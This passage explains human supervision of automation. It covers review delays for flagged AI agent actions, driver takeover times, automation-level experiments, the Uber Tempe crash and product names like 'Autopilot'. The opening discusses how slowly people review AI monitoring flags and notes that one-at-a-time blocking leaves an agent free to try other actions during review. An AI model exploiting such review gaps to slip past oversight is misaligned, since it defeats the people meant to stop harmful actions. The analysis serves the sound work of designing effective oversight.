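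Whether 2 hours and 48 minutes is too long depends on what the agent can do in that time. An agent that takes one action every ten seconds would take about a thousand. If they are all edits to a draft that nobody has used, a person can undo them the next day. If one of them deletes the only copy of a file, it is too late to step in by the time the flag appears, and only a check before the action would help. Some monitors block actions in advance, but according to Pistillo and colleagues they generally block them one at a time, which leaves the agent free to try something else while people are reviewing.

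The delay gets worse when many flags arrive together. Pistillo and colleagues consider an incident that produces 5,000 flags at a company whose staff can review 50 a week:

5,000 flags / 50 flags per week = 100 weeks

The staff would take nearly two years to reach the last flag, and about a year to reach one in the middle of the queue. To clear them all in a week, they would have to work a hundred times faster. If more than 50 new flags arrived each week, the queue would never clear.

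This example is only illustrative, because the 5,000 flags are hypothetical and the rate of 50 comes from another company, Anthropic, so it doesn't describe OpenAI's capacity. The 50 are also what Anthropic's automated filters leave in an ordinary week after sorting through about 100,000 flagged transcripts. Reviewers could presumably work faster in an emergency, though Pistillo and colleagues are unsure that this would be enough. If all 5,000 flags concerned one agent, a reviewer might need to read only a few before stopping it.

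The calculation is still useful, because a company that can review one flag promptly may have no realistic way to review a thousand. Anthropic reports that it almost always completes its reviews within a week of the agent's work. A week may be fine for finding patterns of bad behaviour, but it is far too long for stopping an action in progress. The filters matter too, since a person can't respond in time to something an automated system has left out of the queue.

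A company could avoid the problem by making agents wait for approval, which gives the reviewer as much time as they need. But waiting slows the work down. Anthropic says that sessions with its model Claude are already idle around 80% of the time, waiting for human input. That gives companies a strong reason to let agents continue and have reviewers check the work afterwards, which leaves reviewers less time to step in.

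### What the usual labels leave out

The phrase "human on the loop" applies whether an operator has an hour to act or three seconds, and whether a reviewer at an AI company has one flag waiting or 5,000. Anyone checking whether the supervision works has to find out how much time the person has for each decision.

A level number also doesn't show whether a driver has time to step in. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports tests in which two real cars reached the limits of their steering systems and began to leave their lanes. One car issued its takeover request an average of 0.56 seconds before it left the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. Almost no driver could respond that quickly. But the cars could have had the same level numbers if they had given ten seconds' warning.

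The level of automation does affect when the driver's time to respond begins. A Level 2 driver is supposed to be watching the road, and may see a sharp bend several seconds before the car hands back control. The bend is that driver's first warning, and the late takeover request is a poor backup. A Level 3 driver who is reading a book, as that level allows, has only the request, so a safe takeover would be practically impossible with the same half-second of warning.

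Level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale allows time for a veto but doesn't specify how much. The automation levels that AI companies report for their agents also omit review times.

Flemisch, Kelsch and colleagues (2008), in *Automation spectrum, inner / outer compatibility*, place systems on a single line from fully manual to fully automated. They call this a strongly simplified view and say that designing for timing requires something more precise, such as a diagram of who does what in which order. Adding a time to each step makes it possible to check whether people can step in soon enough. For the OpenAI incident, the diagram would show a flag at 15 minutes, a review at 18 and a stop at 168, beside the moment when harm would become irreversible.

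If the test fails, giving the person more authority won't help. The designer has to provide an earlier sign, make the response quicker or slow the machine down. Zhang and colleagues, for example, recommend longer-range sensors and radio warnings between cars. If none of these leaves enough time for someone who responds slowly, the machine has to be able to make itself safe, and the person shouldn't be described as the safeguard.

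## Choosing how much to automate

When people have time to step in, a designer still has to decide how much of the work to give the machine. More automation usually makes routine work faster and more accurate. It may also leave people less able to cope when the automation fails, because they have had less practice and know less about what is going on.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic account of this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). A designer who thinks operators are unreliable tries to remove them, but still leaves them the tasks the designer doesn't know how to automate. In a process plant, those tasks are mostly watching the automation and taking over when something goes wrong.

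Taking over from an automated system requires skill. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting with a few actions, while an inexperienced one tends to overshoot, so the output swings back and forth around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner when taking over. The process is probably behaving abnormally when the operator has to step in, which calls for more skill than usual.

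The operator also needs to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. An operator who takes over in an emergency doesn't have time to do this.

Monitoring is no easier, because even highly motivated people can't watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour without losing concentration. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A computer may also process too many factors too quickly for anyone to check its work as it runs. The operator can then judge only whether its decisions look acceptable, even though the plant may have installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough.

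Bainbridge suggests several remedies. Operators could control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Automation should fail obviously rather than hide a growing fault by compensating for it, as the China Airlines autopilot did. A plant that can shut down simply and cheaply should do so automatically. If a failure unfolds within seconds, the machine has to respond by itself. If engineers can't make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they shouldn't build the process.

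Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automation may require the most training, because its operators rarely get to practise on the job. She drew together earlier research and industrial experience, which give good reasons to expect a trade-off but don't show how large it is.

### An experiment with ten levels

People who no longer control a system directly are slower to detect failures and worse at recovering from them. Researchers call this the *out-of-the-loop performance problem*. As in driving research, the name refers to a person's involvement, not their authority. In their 1997 conference paper *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley attribute the problem to lapses in vigilance, too much trust in the computer, loss of situation awareness and loss of manual skill. They hoped that intermediate levels of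 automation would reduce it by keeping the operator involved.

They tested this with their own ten-level scale, which divides a task into the functions of monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. The full journal report is Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), and the conference paper appears to describe the same experiment. In the table, "both" means the person and the computer share the function.

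| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| 2. Action support | Both | Person | Person | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Person | Person | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Person | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Person | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
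| 7. Rigid system | Both | Computer | Person | Computer |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

"Shared control" and "supervisory control" have narrower meanings here than elsewhere in the field, so anyone quoting a level should quote its whole row.

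Thirty university students took part. Boxes of different colours and sizes moved across a screen at different speeds towards its centre. The students earned rewards for eliminating boxes and lost points for letting them reach the centre. They couldn't eliminate every box and got no credit for a half-finished elimination, so they had to plan.

Each student completed four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation failed three times at random moments, and the student had to work by hand for a minute. In the other two, the researchers froze the screen three times to test the student's situation awareness.

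| Measure | Best results | Worst results |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes dealt with while the automation worked | Levels 2 and 3 | Manual control was considerably worse than either |
| Boxes that reached the centre | Fewest at levels 7 and 8 | Most at level 1 |
| Recovery after a failure | Levels where the student helped to implement actions | Levels 3 and 8 |
| Understanding of the situation | Levels 6, 8, 9 and 10 | The other levels |

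Levels 2 and 3 show the trade-off most clearly. The student made the plan at both levels. At level 2 the student also helped carry it out, one box at a time, while at level 3 the student queued boxes for the computer to process. Both levels worked well in normal operation, but students recovered poorly from failures at level 3. Kaber and Endsley think this was because queuing let students concentrate on future boxes and ignore the current state of the screen.

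Understanding the situation didn't guarantee a quick recovery. At level 8, where the computer selected the actions, students understood the task relatively well but were among the slowest to regain control. Endsley and Kaber also found that people did worse when they generated options jointly with the computer than when the person or the computer generated them alone. Sharing a function can therefore add work, presumably because the person has to consider the computer's suggestions as well as their own.

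The failures in this experiment were easier to handle than many real ones. The student had to take over at once, so they couldn't miss that the automation had gone wrong. With three failures in ten minutes, the student also had good reason to expect another.

### Combining 18 experiments

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey ran a larger test by combining 18 experiments, including Endsley and Kaber's. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues explain the idea behind the test, which is that as the degree of automation rises, routine performance improves and workload falls, but people do worse when the automation fails. They call this the *lumberjack effect* because taller trees fall harder.

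For each experiment, the 2014 team ranked the versions of the system by degree of automation, considering both the stage automated and the level reached. They then ranked the results and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of +1 means more automation always went with a higher result, −1 means it always went with a lower one, and 0 means there was no consistent relationship.

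| Measure | Experiments with data | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after a failure | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that operators reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The averages support the trade-off, although individual experiments varied widely. Four of the eleven experiments on situation awareness found no effect, and two, including Endsley and Kaber's, found that it improved with more automation. The correlations also don't give the size of an effect in practical terms, so a designer can't tell from −0.34 whether operators recovered two seconds or two minutes later.

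In the six experiments that compared automation that only gathers or analyses information with automation that also selects actions, the researchers found a correlation of +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. They proposed that the main danger comes when automation starts selecting actions, because people who choose the actions themselves keep a better understanding of the system.

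This explanation is plausible, but the −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured performance by hand after a failure. The boundary is a good place for designers to look for problems, but there is too little evidence to make it a rule. The team concluded more generally that no medium level gives the benefits of automation without the drawbacks. When it matters that people can take over by hand, the team advises keeping them at least partly involved in selecting and carrying out actions.

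### The challenge from a nuclear control room

Most of the 18 experiments used students and fairly simple tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed operating crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews carried out realistic procedures manually or with a computerized procedure system at one of three degrees of automation. Situation awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of the lumberjack prediction. The researchers didn't find the predicted changes in workload or in how crews dealt with a failure.

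Wickens and colleagues made five objections.

- **What failed:** A valve in the plant failed to close, but the computerized procedures kept working. An aid that works may well help a crew to manage a broken valve.
- **Situation awareness:** The questionnaire asked which plant measurements were important. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.
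- **The crews' opinions:** Operators' own ratings did show more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation.
- **Sample size:** Only eight crews took part, perhaps too few to reveal a difference.
- **Routine performance:** The study didn't measure it, so it couldn't show whether gains in routine work came at the expense of recovery.

The objection about routine performance seems to rule out any claim that the study tested the whole trade-off. The objection about the valve is less convincing, because plant operators need to notice trouble whether it starts in the automation or in the equipment it controls, and automation can hide equipment faults, as Bainbridge warned. But the study doesn't show what happens when the procedure system itself gives a wrong instruction.

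In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each objection and kept their sceptical conclusion. Their doubts extend beyond this experiment, since they had argued earlier that complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that researchers should learn about them by observing them instead of deducing how people will perform from general data. If they are right, a designer can't take a figure from laboratory experiments and apply it to a refinery. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is still open for complex workplaces and want more studies of this kind. Both positions give a designer reason to test the actual system with the people who will use it.

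### Newer tests

An experiment published in 2025 tested a single failure, which is closer to what operators of reliable systems face. Its 192 participants monitored simulated air traffic. One kind of automation highlighted aircraft on course to come too close and left people to separate them. A higher degree of automation separated the aircraft by itself.

Some participants had both kinds of automation. When only the higher-level system failed, they noticed 23.6 seconds sooner than people who had it alone, and fewer of them missed the failure. The highlighting evidently helped them check the higher-level system's work.

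But when the highlighting failed, people who relied on it alone missed the failure 42 percentage points more often than people with only the higher automation missed that automation's failure. A designer following the proposed boundary would expect the opposite. The participants probably used the highlighting to decide where to look, so they didn't examine the aircraft it left out.

A simple warning system can create the same dependence. Kaber and Endsley describe the 1987 crash of a Northwest Airlines MD-80 at Detroit, which killed all but one of the people on board. The crew hadn't set the flaps and slats correctly for take-off and didn't check them, relying instead on a warning that failed to sound. The warning system didn't choose or carry out any action, so its degree of automation was low. A designer who keeps automation below the boundary still has to consider which checks people will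 stop making.

How automation feels to use may mislead both designers and users. In *Beyond Task Performance* (2025), people drilled together with a robot that gave different amounts of help. Errors fell with each increase in help, but people preferred a moderate amount to the most. They also felt more in control with some help than when drilling by hand. The researchers' explanation is that people feel in control when the result matches what they intended, and the robot helped them hold the drill at the right angle, which they found difficult alone. A user who reports feeling in control may therefore be unable to manage if the help stops.

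*Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) reports a similar gap from a Macquarie University study. Drivers using automation overestimated their situation awareness and readiness to respond, and recognised hazards more slowly than people who were actively driving. Asking drivers whether they feel ready is therefore a poor substitute for testing their readiness.

### Changing the level during the work

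In *adaptive automation*, the division of work between person and machine changes during the job, so the designer doesn't have to choose one level for all of it. Bainbridge's suggestion of a hands-on period in each shift is a simple, scheduled version. More elaborate systems use signs such as heart rate, pupil size and eye movements to estimate how hard a person is working. The machine takes over some tasks if the person seems overloaded and gives them back if the person seems to have too little to do.

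Either the operator or the machine has to decide when to make each change. If the operator decides, they have to notice that they are overloaded and find time to ask for help. If the machine decides, it may take or return a task when the operator doesn't expect it, and the estimate behind that decision may be wrong.

In a study for the US Army, *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025), 24 Army aviators took a computer test that required doing several tasks at once. In some sessions the aviators could choose whether to hand a task to the automation, and in others the system forced the handoff. The researchers also varied whether the display showed the automation's state and the reasons for its behaviour.

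Voluntary handoffs helped the aviators keep track of the situation as control passed back and forth. The aviators also relied on the automation more appropriately and spent less effort checking tasks it was already doing. Forced handoffs combined with the more informative display gave the worst results overall.

To the researchers' surprise, showing the automation's state and reasons increased the aviators' workload, and they understood the situation better without this information. Explanations take time to read, which someone doing several tasks at once may not have, so the result doesn't necessarily contradict the case for better feedback. Vogl and colleagues recommend showing explanations on demand or only in certain phases of a flight, and making changes with the pilot's consent. Their test was much simpler than flying a helicopter, so a designer should check whether a particular crew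 can do without the information before removing it.

Consent is a sensible default for adaptive automation, so in the authority record the machine would need *approval* to change who does what. The exceptions are cases where the person can't answer in time or at all, as when an aircraft might have to take over from an unconscious pilot. The designer should list these cases in advance and make the machine announce the change. Returning a task needs at least as much care as taking one, because handing control back to someone who hasn't accepted it may leave nobody in charge.

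### The test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo with an experimental automated driving system. An operator sat in the driver's seat, with orders to watch the road, keep hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its official investigation as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

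| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | The operator looked down towards a phone that was streaming a television show |
| 5.6 seconds | The system detected the pedestrian but classified her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 seconds | The car came out of a bend onto a straight stretch of road |
| 1.2 seconds | The system determined that a collision was imminent |
| About 1 second | The operator looked up |
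| 0.02 seconds | The operator began to steer left |

The system kept changing its classification of the pedestrian between vehicle, bicycle and other object. Each time, it treated her as a new object and discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't predict her path. Uber's engineers also hadn't designed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

When the system finally detected the emergency, it didn't brake immediately, because Uber had designed it to wait one second before braking hard, in case the alarm was false and to give the operator a chance to act. After that second, it would brake only if it could still avoid the collision, not just to make the impact less severe. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. Tests suggested that Volvo's system could have prevented the crash or at least reduced the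 speed of impact.

The design therefore depended on the operator just when the automation was least able to cope. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin to respond. That isn't long compared with average takeover times, but by the NTSB's calculation it would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

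Uber had made that attention less likely. About five months before the crash, it had reduced the crew from two operators to one, who had to watch the road and make notes on a tablet. A camera pointed at the operator, but supervisors said they rarely reviewed the video. On this trip the operator spent nearly a third of the time looking down, including 26.5 seconds without a break on an earlier pass through the same stretch of road. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and long experience of a machine that usually works makes it harder to keep watching for failures.

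The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of operators and its failure to deal with complacency among the contributing factors. Automation isn't to blame for everything the operator did, because streaming a show while responsible for a moving car is also a deliberate breach of duty. But Uber could have foreseen that some operators would stop watching, and its safety plan included few other safeguards for when that happened.

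After the crash, Uber gave the machine more to do by leaving Volvo's emergency braking on and letting its own system brake to reduce an impact. It also put a second operator back in the car and monitored operators' attention in real time. These last two changes improved supervision without changing the degree of automation, and designers should consider such measures as well as more or less automation.

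### A procedure for choosing

The evidence doesn't support a single best level, but it does show what to measure. A designer can choose in four steps.

1. **Describe two or three realistic options.** Write an authority record for each, and include one option in which the system analyses information but a person selects the action.
2. **Predict the routine gain.** Have ordinary users try each option with their usual workload, and record errors, time and effort. Compare the results with the best manual method.
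3. **Test a failure that the users don't expect.** Let the automation work well for a long time, then make it fail once without warning while users are busy. Some of the tests should involve automation that gives a wrong answer but appears to be working. Record how many people notice, how long they take and whether they recover safely.
4. **Choose on both results.** Reject any option whose failures would be unacceptable, even if its routine results are excellent. Then compare the rest.

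The third step takes many people, because each user can be surprised only once; after the first failure, they will be watching for the next. Small tests can be falsely reassuring. If all eight crews in a test catch a fault, as many as 31% of all crews might still miss it, at the usual 95% confidence. If 30 crews all catch it, that upper limit falls to about 10%.

For failures whose cost is bearable, the comparison in the fourth step can be a calculation:

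yearly cost = cost of routine errors + (failures per year × share of failures missed × cost of a missed failure)

Suppose a water company is choosing how to control the dose of a treatment chemical. The automation fails twice a year, and each failure that goes unnoticed costs $50,000 in wasted water (these figures are invented).

| Option | Routine errors | Missed failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
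| Operator works by hand | $60,000 | None | $60,000 |
| System analyses, operator selects the dose | $30,000 | 2 × 10% × $50,000 = $10,000 | $40,000 |
| System selects and applies the dose | $10,000 | 2 × 40% × $50,000 = $40,000 | $50,000 |

The option with the best routine results isn't the cheapest. If the company can reduce failures to one a year, the totals become $35,000 for the middle option and $30,000 for the fully automated one, so it might decide to automate more. But operators may become less watchful as failures get rarer. If they miss 60% of failures instead of 40%, the fully automated option costs $40,000 and the middle one is cheaper again. The company should repeat the surprise test after improving reliability to check whether operators still catch the same share of failures.

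An average like this is no guide when a missed failure could poison a town. In that case, the company would need a safeguard that works without the operator, such as a valve that limits the dose regardless of the software's setting.

Even a good test measures users soon after training, when their skills are fresh. Someone who has supervised the system for two years may do much worse, for the reasons Bainbridge gave. The designer should therefore plan regular manual practice along with the automation, and test experienced supervisors again before relying on them to take over.

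## Choosing an analogy or a name

Most people who use or buy a machine will never read its authority record. They learn what it does from a comparison with something familiar, either in a sentence ("it works like a horse on a loose rein") or in a product name such as "Autopilot". The comparison also gives them expectations that the designer never stated, and some of these may be false.

Flemisch, Adams and colleagues (2003), in *The H-Metaphor as a Guideline for Vehicle Automation and Interaction*, use an idea from Donald Norman to explain how an analogy helps people understand a machine. The designer and the user never talk, so the user has to form their own picture of how the machine works from the machine itself, its labels and its instructions. An analogy quickly fills the gaps in that picture because the user can apply what they know about something familiar. The standard example is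 the computer desktop, where someone who has used paper folders can guess that dragging a document onto a folder puts it inside.

Only part of an analogy carries over to the new thing. Nobody expects a folder on a screen to tear, for example. Flemisch and colleagues say that a metaphor has a certain "plasticity", so designers can adapt it, though users will stop understanding it if they adapt it too far. But users choose which parts to carry over, usually without noticing. A person who hears that a car is like a horse might think of the reins, or of an animal that won't walk into a ditch.

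### A test for analogies

A writer can check an analogy against the three parts of control in four steps.

1. Describe the machine without any analogy, using its authority record, its feedback and its time budget.
2. For each candidate, write down what an ordinary listener would infer about feedback, speed and authority.
3. Mark every inference that is false of the machine, and work out what someone who believed it would do.
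4. Reject the analogy if that mistake could hurt someone. Otherwise, state the exception alongside it.

The table applies the test to a Level 2 motorway feature. The feature steers and keeps its distance from the car in front, but it misses some hazards and can hand back control with almost no notice. The driver has to watch the road and can override the feature at any time by steering or braking.

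| Analogy | Feedback | Speed | Authority | What is false of this car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand tool | The user feels everything it does | It moves only as fast as the hand | The user decides everything | It steers by itself, and a driver whose hands are off the wheel feels little of it |
| Steering wheel | The driver feels the road through the rim | It responds at once | The car goes where the driver points it | The car goes on steering when the driver lets go |
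| Horse | The rider feels it turn, pull or hesitate | It reacts to danger before the rider does | The rider leads, but the horse may refuse | It misses some hazards, and may not slow down when its data are poor |
| Autopilot | Instruments and alarms report its state | The crew often has minutes to respond | The pilots set it and can switch it off | The driver may have only a second, and has no pilot's training |
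| Copilot | A colleague speaks up about problems | The colleague can take over at once | The captain has the last word | It gives no warning of hazards it hasn't detected, and it can't take over the whole job |
| Employee or butler | A person reports in words | The work can go on for hours unattended | The employee follows orders and fills the gaps with common sense | The driver can't leave it unattended, and it has no common sense to fill the gaps |

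The mistakes in the first two rows differ from those in the last four. A driver who thinks of the feature as a tool or a steering wheel will underestimate what it does and may be startled when it brakes. Thinking of it as a butler is much more dangerous, because the driver will overestimate it and may stop watching.

The last column would change for another machine. For a Level 4 taxi, the steering-wheel comparison is wrong about almost everything, but the butler comparison is nearly right about supervision because the passenger doesn't have to monitor the driving.

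It also depends on the listener. An airline pilot knows that an autopilot holds the course it is set to and needs watching. Someone who has flown only as a passenger may believe it flies the aircraft without needing to be watched. The designer should therefore try the second step on the people who will hear the analogy, because engineers tend to know too much about both the familiar thing and the new one.

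### The horse

Flemisch and five colleagues at NASA's Langley Research Center developed the horse comparison, which they call the H-metaphor, in unusual detail. They ask the reader to imagine cycling through a crowded park, late for an appointment and unsure of the way. The cyclist can't steer and read a map at the same time, and so keeps stopping. A rider on a horse can read the map on the move, because the horse avoids trees and people by itself and the rider can feel through the reins and saddle what it is doing.

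The rider can vary how much control to give the horse. On a *tight rein*, as in dressage, the rider closely directs the horse's movements. On a *loose rein*, the horse chooses its own path while the rider does something else, such as roping cattle. The rider still holds the reins and can tighten them again or make small corrections. Flemisch and colleagues suggest these may be two ends of a continuum. If so, rein control differs from a conventional autopilot, which either controls a particular axis of the aircraft or doesn't. When horse and rider want to go different ways, each feels the other's pull and either can give way.

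The horse also looks after itself. It can see almost all the way round, though not the ground directly in front of its feet, and at a run it relies partly on what it saw several strides earlier. Horses manage this with fairly limited general intelligence. Flemisch and colleagues conclude that engineers should focus on the behaviours that matter for immediate safety instead of trying to reproduce human thought. A vehicle that gets no instructions should stop or avoid danger.

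The equivalent of the reins is a control with force feedback, such as a motorised sidestick. For aircraft, Goodrich, Flemisch and colleagues, in *Application of the H-Mode, a Design and Interaction Concept*, describe a design that works like this:

- **On a tight rein,** the pilot flies with the stick, and the automation stays quiet unless it detects a conflict, such as another aircraft. If the danger is serious enough, it pushes the stick towards safety. The pilot can push back, and once the pilot has clearly shown an informed intention to continue, the automation may reduce its resistance or stop resisting.
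- **On a loose rein,** the automation carries out a defined task, such as following a route or landing. A pilot who rests a hand on the stick can feel its commands. Light pressure adjusts the task, for example by increasing the distance from the aircraft ahead.
- **To tighten the rein,** the pilot takes a firm grip and keeps up the pressure.
- **To loosen it,** the pilot steers towards a marker on the display, such as the start of a holding pattern. The automation offers to fly the pattern, and the pilot accepts with a "yes" signal.

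The design also keeps the pilot involved at important moments. Shortly before landing, the pilot has to confirm that it is safe to continue. If the pilot does nothing, the aircraft breaks off the approach, which is the safer action. At level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, by contrast, the machine proceeds if the person does nothing.

Goodrich and colleagues report an early usability study of a much simpler vehicle that moved only forwards and backwards. A colleague behind a curtain played the automation by moving a second stick, linked electronically to the participant's. Participants knew about the colleague. The researchers asked them what they expected the vehicle to do and adjusted the design to fit. The early design matched most of their expectations, which is encouraging, but the study tested whether people could understand the signals and did not measure whether they would fly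 more safely.

### The horse in a driving simulator

*Cooperative Control and Active Interfaces for Vehicle Assistance and Automation* (Flemisch, Kelsch and colleagues, 2008) describes a test in which ten people steered a simulated car with a motorised sidestick along 3.5 km of winding road. Each person drove by hand, on a tight rein, on a loose rein and with full automation. On the tight rein, the stick nudged the car towards its lane. On the loose rein, it pushed much harder, and the driver only had to add a little force in the curves. With full automation, the driver could let go of the stick.

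The drivers also searched for targets on a second screen. They completed an average of 6.6 searches when driving by hand and 35.2 with full automation. As automation increased, the car kept closer to the centre of its lane and drivers reported less effort.

At the end of the experiment, the automation failed in a curve. All five drivers using full automation left the road, and all five on a loose rein stayed on it. Abbink appears to have had this experiment in mind when arguing for shared control. But the original paper describes an acoustic warning, so the failure wasn't silent, and some of the drivers who recovered briefly crossed into the opposite lane.

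Flemisch and colleagues call the data preliminary and advise caution. Ten drivers is a small sample, but chance alone would rarely produce this split. If five of the ten would have left the road whichever system they used, random assignment would put exactly those five in the full-automation group only once in 252 times. The bigger limitation is that each driver experienced one failure on one curve, at no more than about 50 km/h, using an unfamiliar control.

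The experiment also can't show whether thinking of a horse helped anyone. That would have required giving the same stick to two groups and mentioning horses to only one. The results support keeping the user's hand on the control, which a designer could arrange without the analogy.

### Where the horse misleads

Flemisch and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their comparison and say they don't want a temperamental vehicle. Riding takes a lot of training, and horses need watching even on routine outings. In myth, the flying horse Pegasus threw his rider, who wanted to go too high. Horses also judge where a rider stands in their social order, and a horse that senses uncertainty in its rider may not follow the rider's lead in a dangerous situation.

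The comparison fails most seriously on hazard avoidance. A horse slows down when it is unsure of the ground because it has a body to protect, but a car slows down when uncertain only if its engineers designed it to. The Uber test car in Tempe repeatedly reclassified a pedestrian for more than four seconds before its software registered an emergency. A driver who expects such a car to be as cautious as a horse will look away when they need to be watching the road.

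The horse analogy also doesn't help with long-term planning. Goodrich and colleagues point out that real horses don't worry about what lies hours ahead, so their aircraft would need a separate system for planning the flight. They see this as an advantage, because a pilot who can't program the whole trip in advance has to stay physically involved.

Other metaphors suit other ways of dividing the work. *Towards cooperative guidance and control of highly automated vehicles* (Flemisch, Bengler and colleagues, 2014) describes the horse metaphor alongside Conduct-by-Wire, in which the driver delegates whole manoeuvres through a special interface. This is more like giving an employee a series of short instructions than holding a horse's reins.

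### Horse, butler or elevator

Acting out an analogy can show what it implies. For *Horse, Butler or Elevator?*, Strömberg, Pettersson and Ju (2018) ran three workshops in which 27 people, in eight groups, designed the interaction with a Level 4 car. Each group received cards describing possible relationships between person and vehicle, plus blank cards for inventing their own. After choosing a metaphor, the groups acted out journeys in a mock-up made of four chairs and a car's outline drawn on paper, with props such as a cardboard steering wheel and a wooden block for a pedal.

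The metaphors led them to expect very different cars.

| Metaphor | What participants expected of the car |
|---|---|
| Horse | It stays unobtrusive, hints at a better route through the way it drives, and responds to a small input |
| Guide dog | It pushes back through the controls when the person tries something unsafe |
| Butler who is also a friend | It talks, and keeps asking for input |
| Elevator | It offers a few simple choices and announces things with sounds |
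| "Snarky car" | It turns the steering wheel away from a person who shouldn't be driving |
| "Trust fall" | It "hugs" the person through the seat and belt to show that it has detected an obstruction |

Groups that began with a human relationship mostly designed cars that talked. Those that began with an animal or an object made more use of touch, partly because, as one group remarked, dogs don't talk. The choice of metaphor therefore affected the kind of feedback the car would give before anyone had asked which kind the person needed. A team that wants its car to communicate through the steering wheel should perhaps avoid human metaphors, such as a butler, early in the design.

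Vague metaphors were much less useful. One group chose a shapeshifter and struggled to say anything definite about the design, because a shapeshifter can do almost anything. Even the clearer metaphors began to hold groups back after a while. A participant working with the elevator metaphor wondered whether the car was really more like a plane.

The participants were designers and researchers with some experience of automated vehicles, and Strömberg and colleagues left for later work the question of how ordinary users would understand the results. The study therefore gives good evidence about how metaphors influence a design team, but little about what customers would expect. Strömberg and colleagues also noted that earlier proposals, including the horse, hadn't caught on.

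Two of their nine guidelines are useful for the analogy test. Designers should include a situation in which the person and the vehicle disagree, and invite outsiders to act out the design. Disagreement forces a group to decide who has authority, which is easy to leave vague when everything goes well.

### What a name makes people expect

A product name is often an analogy with no room to state exceptions. To test how much difference a name makes, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,005 drivers by telephone in 2018 (Teoh, 2020, *What's in a name?*). It asked about the names of five Level 2 systems then on sale: Tesla's Autopilot, Cadillac's Super Cruise, Nissan's ProPilot Assist, BMW's Driving Assistant Plus, and Audi's and Acura's Traffic Jam Assist. Each driver heard two of the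 names, chosen at random, without the brand or any description, and said which behaviours would be safe while the system was on.

IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) reports that 48% of respondents thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with a system called "Autopilot", compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names. More respondents also thought each of the other behaviours, including reading a book and texting, would be safe with "Autopilot" than with any other name. Six per cent thought a nap would be safe with "Autopilot", compared with 3% for the others.

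About 800 people answered for each name, so chance would normally shift a figure like 48% by only three or four points, far less than the 15-point gap. Random assignment also means the gap can't be due to different kinds of people hearing different names.

InsideEVs' *IIHS*, a news report on the survey, gives one of the lowest figures, 27%, for Super Cruise. It was the only one of the five systems that didn't warn drivers for taking their hands off the wheel, and it used a camera to check where they were looking. People were therefore most willing to let go with a system that required their hands, and less willing with the one that didn't. In both cases, the name poorly conveyed what the driver had to do.

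Tesla replied that its own research showed something completely different, according to Digital Trends. Both findings could be right if Tesla surveyed owners of its cars, who have at least used the system and could have read the manual. Teoh accepts that a name alone can't teach anyone to use a system, but argues that it still conveys information and shouldn't mislead.

### "Driving" or "riding"

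Plainer terms might help. The AgeLab, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked with the magazine publisher Consumer Reports on alternatives to the SAE labels. *Towards a Human-Centric Taxonomy of Automation Types* (Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues, 2018) reports an online survey of 292 people, whose average age was about 62. Of these, 111 saw the six SAE terms and definitions, and the other 181 saw one of three sets of new terms, such as "Assisted Driving" and "Driverless", with simpler definitions.

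For each term, people ticked the tasks they would have to do: brake and accelerate, steer, monitor the surroundings, respond in an emergency, or none of these. They got one point for each of the five boxes they correctly ticked or left blank. The average score was 2.77 out of 5. Guessing by coin toss would average 2.5, so this is a poor result for both vocabularies.

In six comparisons between the best of the new terms and SAE's, people understood the new term better in two and the SAE term better in two, with no clear difference in the other two. One of the comparisons that favoured the new term was uneven, because it matched "Self-Driving Test Vehicle", a car with a professional supervisor, against SAE's Level 3. The lowest scores were for cars that drive themselves only in some conditions, such as on motorways. Some people may have ticked "steer" because they would have to steer everywhere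 else, a sensible answer that was scored as wrong.

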